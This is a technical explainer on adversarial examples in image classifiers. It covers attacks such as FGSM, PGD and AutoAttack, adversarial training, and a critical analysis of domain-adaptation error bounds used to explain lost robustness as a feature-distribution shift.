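# Feature-space domain shift between natural and adversarial inputs as an explanation of lost robustness

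## Adversarial examples, features and changes of distribution

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph that a deep neural network (a model made of many successive layers of simple numerical operations) labels correctly. An attacker alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then gives a different label, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an altered copy that looked nearly identical to the original but that the network misclassified. Other networks, including some trained on entirely separate images, also misclassified many of these copies.

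Random noise does much less damage than adversarial changes. In the same experiments, noise heavy enough to make handwritten digits hard for people to read still left a network about 51% accurate, while adversarial changes roughly one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size. Researchers still disagree about why such damaging directions exist. One proposed explanation concerns the intermediate quantities the network computes between the pixels and the label.

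### Feature extractor and classifier

Each layer of a network turns the output of earlier layers into a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability (reviewed in Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*).

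It is possible to cut such a network in two at any chosen layer. Call everything up to that layer the feature extractor *F*, and everything after it the classifier *C*. The whole network *f* is then

*f*(*x*) = *C*(*F*(*x*)),

where *x* is the input image. The vector *F*(*x*), which holds the activations at the cut, contains the features of *x*, also called its representation. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the same division under the names "encoder" and "classification head". A common place to cut is just before the logits. In WideResNet-28-10, a network that researchers often use for small images, *F* then turns 3,072 pixel values into 640 features, and *C* is a single linear map from those 640 numbers to ten scores.

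After training, *C* is a fixed function of the features, so an attack that changes the prediction must have changed the features.

### Budgets and attacks

A perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original. To keep it small, researchers set a perturbation budget ε and allow only perturbations whose size, under some stated norm, is at most ε. Two norms cover most of the literature:

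- the max norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single pixel value;
- the Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), is the ordinary length of the perturbation as a vector.

The usual test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, and the usual budget is 8/255 in the max norm, with values scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale that image files normally use, an attack can change a value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. Using the full budget on all 3,072 values produces a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white gives almost the same Euclidean norm, 1.73, but a max norm of 1, about 32 times the budget. Because the two norms permit such different changes, a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and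 budget.

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It relies on the loss *L*, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network's output gets further from the true label *y*. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

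*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

If three pixels have values of 120, 64 and 250 and gradient signs of plus, minus and plus, a perturbation of 8/255 changes the values to 128, 56 and 255. The last would be 258, but the scale ends at 255.

Such small changes can matter because their effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated this with a linear score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values and every weight has size 0.01. Moving each value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017.

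Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step with a smaller step size, recomputing the gradient each time and moving the result back inside the budget if it falls outside. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one that looks for the nearest point with a different label, and one that uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

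### Three error rates

Write P for the probability over images *x* and true labels *y* drawn from the test data. Natural error is the error rate on unmodified images:

natural error = P( *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* ).

Adversarial error depends on a particular attack *A*, which returns one perturbed image *A*(*x*) for each original:

adversarial error under *A* = P( *f*(*A*(*x*)) ≠ *y* ).

Robust error depends on no attack at all. It is the share of images for which some harmful perturbation exists, whether or not anyone has found it:

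robust error = P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that *f*(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* ).

If *A* stays within the budget and fools the network on an image, a harmful perturbation exists for that image, so it also counts toward robust error. If *A* fails, a harmful perturbation may still exist. Adversarial error under *A* therefore cannot exceed robust error. Running more attacks can tighten this bound: if one attack fools a network on 26 of 100 images, another fools it on 28, and at least one of them succeeds on 31, robust error on that sample is at least 31%. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, state the equivalent result for accuracy, that any set of attacks gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

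Accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and researchers have mistaken loose bounds for robustness before. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack and a version of it that needs slightly more computation. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. One cause was numerical rounding. When a network assigns a probability extremely close to 1 to the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if adversarial examples are nearby. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predictions, was enough to make the attack work on one such model. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under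 attack, lists a 2024 model called MeanSparse at 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design.

The same limit applies to any study of features under attack, because researchers can measure features only for perturbed images that some attack has produced. A different attack may change the features differently.

### Adversarial training

The most successful defense on these benchmarks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated against it as training proceeds. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

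min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights that keep this worst loss small. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary training data. Recent CIFAR-10 recipes use ten PGD steps of 2/255 each. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each training step then takes about nine times as much compute as a normal one.

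If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough final loss would guarantee that no allowed perturbation causes an error on the training images. PGD solves it only approximately. Mądry and colleagues tested the approximation by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods will not find much worse perturbations, although, as the researchers acknowledged, isolated ones could still exist.

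### The size of the loss

The table compares accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images with accuracy under AutoAttack at a max-norm budget of 8/255.

| Model | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet-28-10, listed by RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 |
| Early adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 |
| Top leaderboard entry, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 |

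An ordinary network gets about 95% of natural images right and none of the attacked ones. The best entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024 and needed 300 million synthetic training images. It still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported a somewhat higher figure for a transformer, 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% on natural images. Progress since has been slow. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 result in 2026, with a smaller transformer, was 72.03%. Even the strongest of these models loses about 20 points when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

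Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on natural images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found that the 98 adversarially trained models on this leaderboard were on average 7.6 points less accurate on such images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The best ordinary classifier of any kind reaches 99.50%.

Perfect accuracy under attack may not be a sensible target, however. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best model and estimated that human accuracy would level off near 90%, because about one attacked image in ten no longer fitted its original label. Robust error counts a prediction that differs from the original label as a mistake even on those images. Measured against human accuracy instead of a perfect score, the best models fall short by closer to 15 points than 25.

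### Ordinary distribution shift

A change of domain is an older and more familiar explanation for why a good model fails. A domain is a probability distribution over inputs, or over the features they produce. Training fits a network to examples from one domain, and test error measures its performance on new examples from that same domain. If a network trained on photographs of sunny streets is given photographs of foggy ones, or photographs from a different camera, the domain has changed and accuracy usually drops, even though the correct labels for the objects are the same.

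A one-feature example shows how a shift in the data can raise a classifier's error. Suppose two equally common classes differ in a single number, which is normally distributed with mean −1 in the first class, mean +1 in the second and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The best rule puts the dividing line at 0 and misclassifies about 16% of inputs. If a new camera adds 1 to every reading, the same rule misclassifies half of the first class and about 2% of the second, so its overall error rises to 26%. This happens because the data have moved relative to the dividing line. The classes are as easy to separate as before, and moving the line to 1 would bring the error back to 16%.

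### Adversarial inputs as a second domain

Applying an attack to every image in a domain produces a second set of images with its own distribution. Early researchers suspected that this distribution was unusual. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling rarely hits, and Goodfellow and colleagues thought that models do well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that are improbable under the data distribution. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a later review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), lists among the explanations that perturbations push an image off the "manifold" of natural inputs, the thin region of pixel space that real photographs occupy.

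Natural images and their adversarial versions are very close in pixel space, since no pixel value changes by more than 8/255. They could be much farther apart in feature space, because small changes to thousands of pixels can add up from layer to layer. This shift also differs from one caused by fog or a new camera, which doesn't depend on the network. An attacker computes the perturbation from the network's own gradients, so each combination of network, attack and perturbation budget has its own adversarial domain.

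A perturbation that changes the prediction must move some features. But if a perturbed cat's features landed among those of ordinary dogs, *C* would misclassify it even though its features resembled those of natural images. The feature-shift explanation makes the stronger claim that natural and adversarial images produce two different distributions of features. On this account, training fitted *C* to the natural one, and *C* fails on the other for the same reason that the dividing line at 0 failed with the new camera. Proponents have developed this claim into a formal argument with a bound on the error and, in one version, tied it to batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales features using their averages.

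## The argument and the error bound behind it

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, formalize the feature-shift explanation. They treat natural and attacked images as two domains and borrow an error bound from domain adaptation, the study of how to adapt a classifier trained on one domain to another. They conclude from the bound that bringing the two feature distributions closer should lower the error under attack. Levi, Attias and Kontorovich (2021), in *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a related bound.

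### The four premises

Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Small changes to the input produce large changes in the features.
2. The changed features follow a different distribution from natural features.
3. The classifier *C* fails because of that difference.
4. Removing the difference restores robustness.

Measurements on single images can show how far an attack moves the features, and comparing large sets of natural and adversarial features can show whether their distributions differ. Neither would show that the difference causes the errors, since an attack could shift the features in one way but fool the classifier through a different change. Retraining a network so that the difference disappears comes closer to a causal test, but retraining also changes many other things about the network.

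The premises also do not each follow from the one before, because "shift" has at least three meanings. For example, features can move a long way without any change in their overall distribution.

### Three meanings of shift

- **Paired displacement** is the distance ‖*F*(*x*′) − *F*(*x*)‖ between the features of one image before and after the attack.
- **Marginal shift** is a change in the distribution of features over all images, with labels ignored.
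- **Class-conditional shift** is a change in the distribution of features among images of the same true class.

If an attack perturbs every image but leaves the labels unchanged, the class proportions stay the same. The marginal feature distribution is then a mixture of the class-conditional distributions in fixed proportions, so it can shift only if at least one of them shifts. A class-conditional distribution can shift only if the features of some images change. Neither implication holds in reverse. If an attack swaps the features of two cat photographs, the features of both images change but the distribution for cats does not. If it swaps the features of the cats with those of an equal number of dogs, both class-conditional distributions change but the marginal distribution does not.

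A shift that is hard to detect in any single feature can also be easy to detect across all of them. Suppose a class has 640 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attack raises every one by 0.1. The best possible rule for telling natural values from attacked ones is right 52% of the time if it uses one feature and about 90% of the time if it uses all 640.

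Papers on the subject do not always distinguish these meanings. Levi and colleagues say they aim to make the features of an image and its attacked copy approximately equal, which is a claim about pairs. But their supporting figure, according to its caption, compares the mean and standard deviation of five randomly chosen features across the two sets of images. These statistics could match perfectly even if the features in every pair were far apart.

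### The bound

The bound comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), in which Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues asked when a classifier trained on a source domain will work on a target domain. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on one group's email, then given to a new user. Bashivan and colleagues treat natural features as the source and adversarial features as the target.

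Fix the feature extractor *F* and the attack. Let D be the distribution of natural features and D′ the distribution of adversarial ones. Let H be the set of classifiers that could sit on top of *F*, such as all linear maps from 640 features to ten scores. For a classifier *h* in H, write err(*h*) for its natural error and err′(*h*) for its error on D′. Then

err′(*h*) ≤ err(*h*) + ½ *d*(D, D′) + λ.

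The second term contains the HΔH-divergence (pronounced "H delta H"):

*d*(D, D′) = 2 · max over *h*₁, *h*₂ in H of | P_D(*h*₁ ≠ *h*₂) − P_D′(*h*₁ ≠ *h*₂) |.

Any two classifiers in H disagree at one rate on natural features and at another, possibly equal, rate on adversarial features. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs, so half the divergence lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 when every pair disagrees equally often in both domains.

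The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any one classifier in H can achieve on the two domains:

λ = min over *h* in H of [ err(*h*) + err′(*h*) ].

Call the classifier that achieves this minimum *h*\*. The proof takes three steps.

1. If *h* is wrong on an adversarial input, either *h*\* is wrong on it too or the two disagree. So err′(*h*) ≤ err′(*h*\*) + P_D′(*h* ≠ *h*\*).
2. By the definition of the divergence, the rate of disagreement can rise by at most ½ *d* between the domains. So P_D′(*h* ≠ *h*\*) ≤ P_D(*h* ≠ *h*\*) + ½ *d*(D, D′).
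3. On natural inputs, *h* and *h*\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. So P_D(*h* ≠ *h*\*) ≤ err(*h*) + err(*h*\*).

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, where λ = err(*h*\*) + err′(*h*\*). Ben-David and colleagues state the result for two classes, but the steps depend only on whether predictions agree, so they also work for ten.

The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 misclassifies about 5.2% of natural images and all images under AutoAttack. For that network, the bound implies that ½ *d* + λ is at least 94.8%, but it does not determine how much each term contributes. The divergence may be large, which would fit premise 2. Or λ may be large, meaning that no classifier in H has low error on both domains, in which case the two feature distributions could even be identical.

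Ben-David and colleagues also prove a simpler bound, whose distance compares the probabilities of every possible region of the input space. They go further because nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples and because it is stricter than the problem requires. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) explains that it is too strict because the simpler bound allows for errors spread over any region, while the classifiers in H can produce only some regions. The HΔH-divergence counts only regions where two members of H disagree.

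### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Searching through all pairs of classifiers is impractical, so researchers train a domain discriminator, a classifier *g* that receives a feature vector and guesses whether it is natural or adversarial. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, showed how its accuracy relates to the divergence. If *a* is the accuracy of the best available discriminator on equal numbers of natural and adversarial features, then

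½ *d*(D, D′) ≤ 2*a* − 1.

This is because any two classifiers can be used to guess the domain. Suppose they disagree on 10% of natural features and 60% of adversarial ones. Guessing "adversarial" when they disagree and "natural" when they agree is right for 60% of adversarial features and 90% of natural ones, an accuracy of 75%. The formula turns 75% into 0.5, which is the gap between 60% and 10%. If the distributions are identical, no discriminator does better than 50%, and the estimate is 0.

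For the inequality to hold, the set of possible discriminators must include every rule that checks whether two label classifiers disagree. Ganin and Lempitsky consider this realistic because the researcher chooses the discriminator's design. For example, it could contain two copies of the label classifier, followed by a small network that detects when their outputs differ.

In practice, researchers train the discriminator on part of the mixed data, measure its error *e* on the rest and report 2(1 − 2*e*), which lies between 0 and 2 and is usually called the proxy A-distance. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes this procedure.

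The estimate can be too high if a flexible discriminator picks up differences that no pair of classifiers in H would reveal, or too low if a poorly trained one fails to detect a large shift. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a linear discriminator on an easier substitute loss because finding the best one is computationally intractable, and they noted that the result does not give a valid upper bound on target error. High accuracy on held-out data is therefore good evidence that some shift exists, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that none does.

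This weakens a claim that Bashivan and colleagues make for their training method. They argue that ordinary adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on the true adversarial error, because its attacks are imperfect, whereas their method minimizes a conservative upper bound. But the quantity their method lowers omits λ and comes from a trained discriminator, which may be far from the best one. The features also come from the same kind of imperfect attack.

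The full theorem has one more term, for estimating the divergence from a finite sample. With *m* unlabeled examples from each domain, it is

4 · √( (2*v* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m* ),

where *v* is the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of how flexible a set of classifiers is, and the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ. For two-class linear classifiers on 640 features, *v* is 641. With 10,000 images per domain and 95% confidence, the term comes to about 4.5, although an error rate can never exceed 1. Getting it down to 0.1 would take roughly 37 million images per domain. At the scale of these experiments the theorem guarantees nothing numerically, and researchers use it as a guide to what they should try to reduce.

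A small divergence does not ensure a low error, even when the divergence is estimated accurately. In the 2006 paper, Ben-David and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original three million features, a discriminator could easily tell the two kinds of text apart. The estimated distance was 1.796 out of 2, and the tagging error on the abstracts was 25.3%. Randomly projecting the features onto 200 dimensions cut the distance to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1%. A representation designed to preserve useful correspondences between the domains had almost the same distance, 0.211, but an error of only 21.6%. The random projection made the domains harder to tell apart by discarding much of the information needed for tagging.

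### The constant

Bashivan and colleagues describe the last term of the bound, λ, as constant with respect to *h*, and they try to lower the other two terms. This description is correct if the feature extractor and the set of adversarial features are fixed, because λ is then a minimum over all of H and doesn't depend on the choice of *h*. However, both the extractor and the adversarial features change during training.

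The adversarial features change because each network has its own adversarial domain. If a trainer replaces *C* and the attacker responds, the new attack produces a new D′, with its own divergence and λ. Bashivan and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial domain keeps changing during training.

The feature extractor also changes, because the method is designed to change it. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, compared the bound's terms on raw inputs and on features. Passing the inputs through a feature extractor cannot raise the divergence or lower λ. Training that reduces the divergence may therefore increase λ, and in ordinary domain adaptation nobody would notice, because measuring λ requires target labels, which are missing.

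Their example uses points in a square centered on zero, with the label depending on whether the vertical coordinate is positive. Source points fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and target points fill the other two. The feature extractor must keep just one coordinate. Whichever it keeps, the source and target features have identical distributions, so the divergence is zero, and some classifier has zero source error. That classifier is also right on every target point if the extractor keeps the vertical coordinate, but wrong on every target point if it keeps the horizontal one, because points on the left are in the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Only λ differs between the two cases, at 0 for the vertical coordinate and 1 for the horizontal one.

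Bashivan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one function correctly labels every image in both domains, and that a matching function on features does the same. If that second function belongs to H, λ is zero and a small divergence guarantees that the adversarial error is close to the natural error. But the assumption rules out an attacked image of a cat that has the same features as a natural image of a dog. Where inputs with different labels share a feature vector, Ben-David and colleagues could define only an average label in 2006, and Johansson and colleagues show that this average can differ between domains even when the labels of the inputs do not.

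Two vectors of 640 real numbers will seldom match exactly, so for any finite set of images some function of the features probably gives the right labels, though it could be extremely complicated. The value of λ depends instead on whether a single member of H, such as one linear map, can correctly classify both the natural and the adversarial features.

The bound that Levi and colleagues use has a similar weak point. It includes what they call a trade-off term, which compares the best classifier for natural data with the best one for adversarial data. They say this term does not depend on the training algorithm's output, which is true if H is fixed in advance. But if H is the set of classifiers available on top of a trained feature extractor, the extractor is part of that output, and the term can grow during training.

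λ is easier to estimate for adversarial examples than in ordinary domain adaptation, because an attacked image keeps the label of the original. A researcher can get an upper estimate by freezing *F*, training one new classifier on natural and adversarial features together, and adding its test error rates on the two. This would show whether a single classifier could have handled both sets of features. It would not make the network robust, since an attacker could then attack the new classifier.

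### Two worked examples

In a simple example, two equally common classes have a single feature, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of −2 in the first class and +2 in the second. A classifier with its threshold at 0 misclassifies 2.3% of natural inputs. An attack adds 4 to the feature of every input in the first class and subtracts 4 from that of every input in the second. This swaps the two distributions, so the error rises to 97.7%.

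The pooled distribution is still an equal mixture of a bump at −2 and a bump at +2, so the divergence is 0 and a discriminator without the labels can do no better than guess. The constant λ accounts for the whole failure. At any value of the feature, the chance that the correct label is "first class" in the natural data equals the chance that it is "second class" in the adversarial data. Whatever a classifier predicts there, its error probabilities on the natural and adversarial data add up to 1, so λ equals 1.

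This example keeps the same two classes and adds a second feature, normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The classifier still uses only the first feature. The attack adds 10 to the second feature of every input, so the classifier's error remains at 2.3%. A discriminator can now separate the domains by checking whether the second feature is above 5, with an error rate of about three in ten million.

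The table lists these alongside the new-camera example from the previous section. In the two one-feature cases, H contains every single-threshold rule, and in the two-feature case it contains every straight-line rule in the plane.

| Case | Error before | Error after | ½ *d* | λ | Bound on error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera adds 1 to every reading | 15.9% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 77.6% |
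| Attack swaps the classes | 2.3% | 97.7% | 0% | 100% | 102.3% |
| Attack moves an ignored feature | 2.3% | 2.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 106.8% |

The bound holds in all three cases, but it is close to the true error only in the swap, where it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative. The error and the divergence are also unrelated across the cases, since the error is largest when the divergence is zero and does not change when the divergence is largest.

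The bound depends heavily on the choice of H. If H in the last case contained only thresholds on the first feature, the divergence would be 0 and the bound would be 6.8%. A discriminator trained on all of the features can't distinguish movement that affects predictions from movement that doesn't. In WideResNet-28-10, the 640 features affect predictions only through the nine independent differences between ten scores. At least 631 independent directions in its feature space therefore have no effect on any prediction, and a discriminator may use movement along any of them.

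### How much shift an error implies

Some kind of shift must accompany every successful attack. To see why, consider pairs made up of a feature vector and a true label. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. "The classifier's prediction differs from the label" is one such event, and its probabilities in the two domains are the natural error and the adversarial error. Therefore

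err′(*C*) − err(*C*) ≤ TV(natural pairs, adversarial pairs).

The error bound requires no assumptions about the network, the attack or the set H. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (2021) similarly proves that, for two-class problems, a measure of transfer built from differences in error never exceeds the total variation distance between the domains.

In the swap, the error rises by 95.4 percentage points and the total variation distance is also 95.4%, so the bound holds with equality. When the attack moves a feature the model ignores, the distance is practically 100% but the error does not rise.

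For the ordinary WideResNet, whose error rises from 5.2% to 100%, the distance must be at least 94.8%. Because the attack doesn't change the label proportions, this distance is the average of the class-conditional shift over classes. A successful attack therefore guarantees a large class-conditional shift, so finding one adds no new information. A discriminator that receives the true label along with the features could reach 97.4% accuracy on this network just by running *C* and answering "adversarial" whenever *C*'s prediction differs from the label.

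As the swap shows, marginal shift isn't guaranteed in the same way unless we also assume that features determine labels identically in both domains. Under that assumption, the distance between the pairs reduces to the distance between the features alone. *Beyond H-Divergence* (2020) makes the same reduction for a bound based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. With a common labeling function assumed, a large rise in error would prove a large marginal shift without any need to measure it. Much of the support that premise 2 seems to give the argument therefore comes from this assumption.

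The explanation must include the claims that adversarial features lie where few natural features of any class do, and that *C* fails because it had no training there. Otherwise it only restates that the attack succeeded. Alternatively, *F* may give an attacked cat the features of an ordinary dog, which *C* then labels as it was trained to. Both accounts predict errors and a class-conditional shift, but they differ on marginal shift and on whether *F* or *C* is at fault.

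### Aligned features with the wrong labels

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that training a network to remove marginal shift can hurt performance, even though it should help if that shift is the problem. A feature extractor that gives every input the same features removes all shift but ruins accuracy on the source, so they looked for a case in which source error could stay low.

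In their example, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 for those above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 for those below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 only between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain. If the feature extractor adds 1 to each source input and subtracts 1 from each target input, both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and match perfectly. But the upper half of that interval has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target, and the lower half has the reverse. Any classifier on these features is therefore wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so its two error rates sum to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the whole target.

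Before alignment, the divergence was large and λ was 0. Aligning the features removed the divergence but raised λ to 1. The result has the same structure as the swap of two classes, but here the trainer's own feature extractor produces it. The example applies to adversarial training as much as to domain adaptation, since each label makes up half of each domain.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced λ with a term that is easier to interpret. In their version of the upper bound, target error is at most the source error, plus a divergence between the input distributions, plus the average difference between the two domains' labeling functions. When the bound is applied to features, the last term measures how often the same features have different correct labels in the two domains. It is zero if the domains share a labeling function, and it equals 1 after the alignment in their example.

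The same paper contains a lower bound, which carries over to adversarial examples much less readily. Let *J* be the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the label proportions of the two domains differ by at least as much as their feature distributions do on this scale, then

err + err′ ≥ ½ ( *J*(label proportions) − *J*(features) )².

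Suppose one class makes up 50% of the source and 90% of the target, and the features match perfectly. Any classifier then predicts that class equally often in both domains, so it must get the proportion wrong in at least one of them. The formula gives a lower bound of 7.3% on the sum of the two error rates. Simple counting gives a stronger bound of 40%, because the predicted share can't be close to both 50% and 90%.

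Zhao and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this when they trained networks to transfer between three digit-image datasets that contain the ten digits in different proportions. Accuracy on the target rose in under ten iterations and then gradually fell, even though accuracy on the source kept improving.

An attack that perturbs every image and preserves its label leaves the label proportions unchanged. The first distance in the formula is then zero, and the lower bound guarantees only that the total error is at least zero. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the bound is also uninformative about the paper's own two-interval example. It could matter in an adversarial study that keeps only the successful attacks. If cats are easier to attack than trucks, the remaining images will include too many cats, and a discriminator might detect that imbalance instead of anything unusual about adversarial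 features.

### Matching class by class

The failures above all depend on matching the pooled features while the classes inside them change places. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, ask for more: for each class, the features of its members should have the same distribution in both domains. They then bound the difference between the two error rates:

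| err − err′ | ≤ *L* · *B* + 2(*k* − 1) · Δ.

Here *L* is the total difference in label proportions between the two domains, *B* is the highest source error on any class, and *k* is the number of classes. Δ is the largest change between domains, over all pairs of classes, in how often the classifier gives members of one class the label of the other. A label-preserving attack makes *L* zero. If each class has the same feature distribution in both domains, the classifier mislabels its members at the same rates in both, so Δ is zero. When *L* and Δ are both zero, the two error rates are equal.

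The total variation argument leads to the same conclusion and also covers imperfect matches. If the best possible discriminators, one for each class, average 55% accuracy, the adversarial error can exceed the natural error by at most 10 percentage points. As before, a trained discriminator may be much less accurate than the best possible one.

This idea is hard to apply in ordinary domain adaptation because the target examples have no labels, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues devote much of their paper to working around the problem. Adversarial examples do have labels, which Bashivan and colleagues use to train their discriminators separately for each class, so they aim for a stronger match than the one in the theorem they cite. Levi and colleagues use a discriminator that doesn't use labels, but their training loss also penalizes mistakes on adversarial images, and swapping classes would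 make that penalty very large.

Class-by-class matching therefore establishes a version of premise 4, with two limits. First, the errors can be equal but high. A ten-class network that gives every image identical features matches perfectly and is wrong 90% of the time in both domains. Second, matching equates natural error only with error under the attack whose features were matched, so, as Bashivan and colleagues acknowledge, there is no guarantee against attacks they did not test.

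The result also gives little support to premise 3. Matching the class distributions would equalize the two error rates whatever had caused the difference, even if the feature extractor had been mapping adversarial images of cats to dog features. To test whether adversarial features are unusual, researchers have to measure them in networks not trained to match the two domains.

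## How far a perturbation moves the features of a single input

Premise 1, that small changes to the input produce large changes in the features, is the easiest of the four to check. A researcher runs an image and its adversarial copy through the same network and compares the two feature vectors. Whether the difference counts as large depends on the baseline, such as the effect of random noise or the usual variation among the features of natural images.

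### Amplification

The simplest case is a single linear unit, whose output is the weighted sum Σ *wᵢxᵢ*. If an attack changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by

ε · Σ |*wᵢ*|.

If the signs of the changes are random, the typical movement is ε · √(Σ *wᵢ*²). With *n* weights of equal size, the aligned change has √*n* times the effect of the random one. This ratio is about 55 for the earlier example of 3,072 inputs and about 388 for a 224 × 224 color image, which has 150,528 values.

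The unit's output also varies from one natural image to the next. If the 3,072 pixel values in the earlier example varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the output would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the attack's shift of 0.96 would be about seven times that. But neighboring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so a unit with smooth weights varies much more across natural images, and the same shift is smaller relative to that variation. A unit that responds to fine, rapidly alternating patterns varies less, so an attack can move it far outside its usual range.

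A perturbation can move the features far if it aligns with directions that later layers amplify, even though it cannot align with the weights of every unit in a layer. If each of 20 layers increased the perturbation by 20% relative to the features, its relative size would grow by a factor of about 38. Random noise spreads over all directions, so the layers amplify little of it.

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured this growth in Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At each layer *l* they computed the relative perturbation

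*E*ₗ = ‖*f*ₗ(*x*′) − *f*ₗ(*x*)‖ / ‖*f*ₗ(*x*)‖,

where *f*ₗ(*x*) holds the activations at that layer and the norm is the sum of absolute values. They averaged it over 30 images attacked with a budget of 16/255. At the top of the network, the relative perturbation was much larger for adversarial images than for images with random noise.

They then tried to clean the attacked images with two denoisers. The first, trained to restore the original pixels, cut the average pixel error by about 62%, but the classifier's accuracy hardly changed, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer and became almost as large as it was without cleaning. The second was trained to restore the original logits. Its images were further from the originals in pixels than the attacked images were, yet accuracy rose to 69.2%, and the perturbation at the final layer was close to that from random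 noise.

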